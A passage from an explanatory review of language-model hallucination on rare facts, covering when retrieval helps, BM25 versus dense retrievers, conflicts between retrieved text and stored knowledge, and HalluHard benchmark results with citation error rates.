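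To apply such a cut-off, a system needs to estimate *p* for each question. It can use popularity, or the same confidence scores and probes used for abstention, which have the same weaknesses here. Very small models give poor confidence estimates, but this matters less for search because they should search almost every time anyway. Larger models need the estimate more, because they can answer enough questions without searching for it to be a real choice.

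The most difficult cases are subjects that a model only partly recognises. In a side experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues used the same templates to ask about invented artworks and research papers and about real but little-known ones, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models tended to decline to answer when the item was invented, but often made up an answer when it was real and obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves enough traces in the training text to prompt a guess, while an invented one leaves none.

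If the same signal triggers a search, a model would look up the invented painting, which no page describes. It would answer from memory about the real one, even though a gallery's website might describe it in full. The effect of thinking on this behaviour varied by model. GPT-5.2 declined much more often with thinking, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

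### Finding the right page

Search systems can also do worse on rare facts. BM25 gives more weight to uncommon words, so an unusual surname is a strong clue even if the person is new to the system. A dense retriever such as Contriever uses a neural network to turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It can match a question to a passage with different wording, but it has to represent an unfamiliar name using what it learned in training.

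Models did better on PopQA as a whole with Contriever, a dense retriever, than with BM25, but they did better with BM25 on the least popular subjects. Mallen and colleagues note that the result for the least popular subjects agrees with a 2021 paper by Sciavolino and colleagues, *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*. A system that uses only a dense retriever may therefore be weakest on the subjects where the language model most needs help. Running both kinds of search would be a natural precaution.

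Word matching doesn't fully solve the problem, since BM25 also did somewhat worse on rare facts in Kandpal and colleagues' tests. Word matching can easily retrieve the wrong page for the shared names that Xion and colleagues found in PopQA, because a famous namesake's page contains the same name many more times.

Fetching more pages raises the chance that one of them contains the answer. But it also adds irrelevant text, which lowered accuracy for nanochat, and it can leave the right page in the middle of a long prompt, where some models use it less well. The simulated router in the Arabic study reached 87% accuracy only because the simulation left out all these problems.

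### A page without the answer

Even a relevant page may leave out the requested fact. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2025) found that models abstain less and make more errors when the supplied text doesn't contain the answer. GPT-3's results on PopQA show that an older model can lose a lot of accuracy this way.

Newer models can do much better when information is obviously missing, as it was in Şenol and colleagues' blacked-out documents. But a retrieved page doesn't mark where a fact is missing. It may give a composer's birthplace and training but not the teacher the user asked about, and it may mention another musician who could be mistaken for that teacher.

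A page about a different subject with the same name is even harder to detect, because it contains a plausible answer. For instance, a search for Stuart Woods's *Choke* may well return the page for Chuck Palahniuk's novel, which would seem to confirm GPT-4's mistaken memory. Only the year in the question shows that the page is about the wrong book.

One remedy is to check whether the retrieved text is sufficient before using it, as the automatic grader in *HalluHard* does. For each claim, a language model writes a search query, reads the results, and decides whether they are enough to reach a verdict. If they are not, it rewrites the query and searches again, up to five times. The grader opens whole documents, including PDFs, because the short extracts from search engines often omit the sentence that matters.

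Fan and colleagues had the grader and two postgraduates judge whether sources supported more than 120 claims. The grader agreed with the postgraduates' shared verdict 87.9% of the time, and the postgraduates agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. An older method that reads only the extracts reached 81.8%. Reading the full text therefore helps, but even a grader built for this task disagreed with people on about one claim in eight.

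### When the page contradicts the model's memory

Sometimes the page does answer the question, but the answer conflicts with what the model learned in training. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, use the example of the men's football world champions, who were Argentina until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that match should follow an up-to-date page, but not a page that someone wrote to deceive it.

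They tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In the main test, they gave each model a false statement, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked it for that country's capital. They made 47,299 prompts by pairing 218 countries with the capitals of other countries. Five smaller sets of prompts covered athletes' sports, authors, official languages, company founders, and company headquarters.

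Averaged over the six sets, the models gave the answer from memory 24% of the time. The share was 58% for official languages, 30% for capitals and only 7% for company founders. Part of this variation comes from what the models had stored. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name any of the books' authors even without a false statement in the prompt, so they had no stored answer to give instead. The same is usually true of rare facts, so a model will tend to accept what the page states, which helps only if the page is right.

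Larger models answered from memory more often (the rank correlation with size was 0.53). In 17 of the 31 models, answers from memory were also clearly more common for countries whose names occur more often in text. That pattern disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models, trained on 36 trillion tokens, may have firmly memorized even the countries mentioned less often. They add that their measure of word frequency may not match the private training text. Both explanations are plausible, but a list of countries is a poor test of rare facts anyway, because even the least known countries have been written about at length.

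Further training and prompt wording also had large effects that were hard to predict. Training after pretraining made the Qwen3 models rely less on memory, by 12.7 points on average, but made the Instruct versions of Mistral's Ministral 3 models rely on it more, by 20.9 points. Wording had an even stronger effect. Qwen3-14B gave the real capital 0% of the time when asked a plain question after the false statement, but 95% of the time when the prompt instead ended with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of".

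Stating the falsehood twice was enough to make 85–97% of the Pythia models' answers follow it. All 31 models also followed it more often, by a median of 19 points, when a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on the falsehood replaced the bare statement. Web searches can easily return errors that are both repeated and elaborated, because sites copy each other and an error may appear in several well-written articles. A system that treats five matching pages as five independent sources could therefore make the problem worse.

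These experiments used plain text without a chat format, limited answers to ten tokens and allowed no reasoning beforehand. A current assistant that can compare sources before it answers may be misled less often by a false page. Fouilhé and colleagues show that no single test prompt can establish whether a model relies on its context, because rewording the prompt can reverse the result.

### Facts that no search returns

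Neither a search nor a model's weights can supply a fact that was never published, as may be the case for a private person's birthday. Other facts are published only in places the search tool doesn't cover. PopQA's answers come from Wikidata, but the search covered only Wikipedia paragraphs, so some of the search's failures may concern facts that none of those paragraphs stated. Similarly, a model can't retrieve a detail from a PDF it can't open.

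*HalluHard* tests models where such details matter. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. In the first three fields, the model under test must cite a source for its factual claims, and the grader checks up to five claims from each reply. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist, is misdescribed or doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. For programming, the hallucination rate is the share of replies with at least one invented package, function or similar error.

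| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. But GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly on legal questions and Claude's on programming, though both increases are small enough to be due to chance. The comparison also favours search, because without it a model has to cite papers and guidelines from memory, which few people could do either. Newer models have since replaced both, so these rates describe the systems of early 2026.

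For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report failures of the reference and failures of the content separately. From their figures we can also work out how often a claim was unsupported when the reference itself was sound:

| Model | Bad reference | Content not supported | Not supported, among sound references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 66% |
| The same with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 49% |
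| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| The same with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |

Web search nearly eliminated invented and garbled references. But when GPT-5.2 cited a real paper correctly, the paper still failed to support the claim about half the time. Readers are unlikely to notice this error, because the link works and the title fits the subject. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but said its questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when in fact its questions must have answers that don't change over time.

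Fan and colleagues think frequency is again the cause. Titles of papers and names of functions appear all over the web, while the details of a paper usually appear only in its full text. They add that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Claude also cited more encyclopedias than GPT-5.2, which cited more research papers. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from citing sources that are easier to read, and a specialist might prefer the harder ones.

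This also explains how an ordinary question can require rare facts. One of the research questions is how survival analysis, a branch of statistics, handles incomplete observations. The answer is in any textbook, but the model also has to attribute each point to a particular paper and report what the paper found, which requires more obscure knowledge. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. The averages combine the two, so they don't show how much worse the models did on the little-known papers.

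Errors can also persist through a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies, and hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in the fields that required citations. The model's earlier replies stay in its context, so it can treat its own mistake as supplied text. In programming, the hallucination rate fell with each turn, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower.

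### Can a model look everything up?

The success of search on short questions suggests that stored knowledge may no longer matter much. A developer could build a small model that reads well and let it search for every fact, instead of using parameters to store rare ones. This would also avoid the limits on how much the weights can store. The PopQA result for the model with 2.7 billion parameters and GPT-5's score on SimpleQA both support this idea.

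The main objection is that people ask for much more than single facts. The two postgraduates found more than 120 claims in ten replies to *HalluHard*'s research questions, or about 12 per reply. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a reply with 12 claims has a 54% chance of being entirely right. A model that searches once or twice before writing such a reply will still take many of its statements from memory, including some it doesn't recognise as doubtful.

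A model also needs knowledge to search. It has to choose words that the right page is likely to contain, notice when a page is about a namesake, and judge which of two conflicting sources to believe. A model that knew nothing about books would have no reason to suspect that two novels share the title *Choke*. The nanochat models did better on passages about facts they had seen in training, which is weaker evidence for the same point.

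Software can still check every claim in a reply after it is written, by extracting the claims and looking up each one, as the *HalluHard* grader does. The web searches for grading ten replies cost about $0.11, and the language model that read the results cost more. Each claim can take up to five rounds of searching, so a reply with 12 claims could need 60. This much checking may be reasonable for a legal brief or a question about a drug dose, but it's hard to justify for casual questions.

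For everything else, the practical option is to check only the claims most likely to be wrong. This again requires a signal that identifies them, and the signal has to work on single statements within a long reply, where *HalluHard* found models much less likely to abstain than on short questions.
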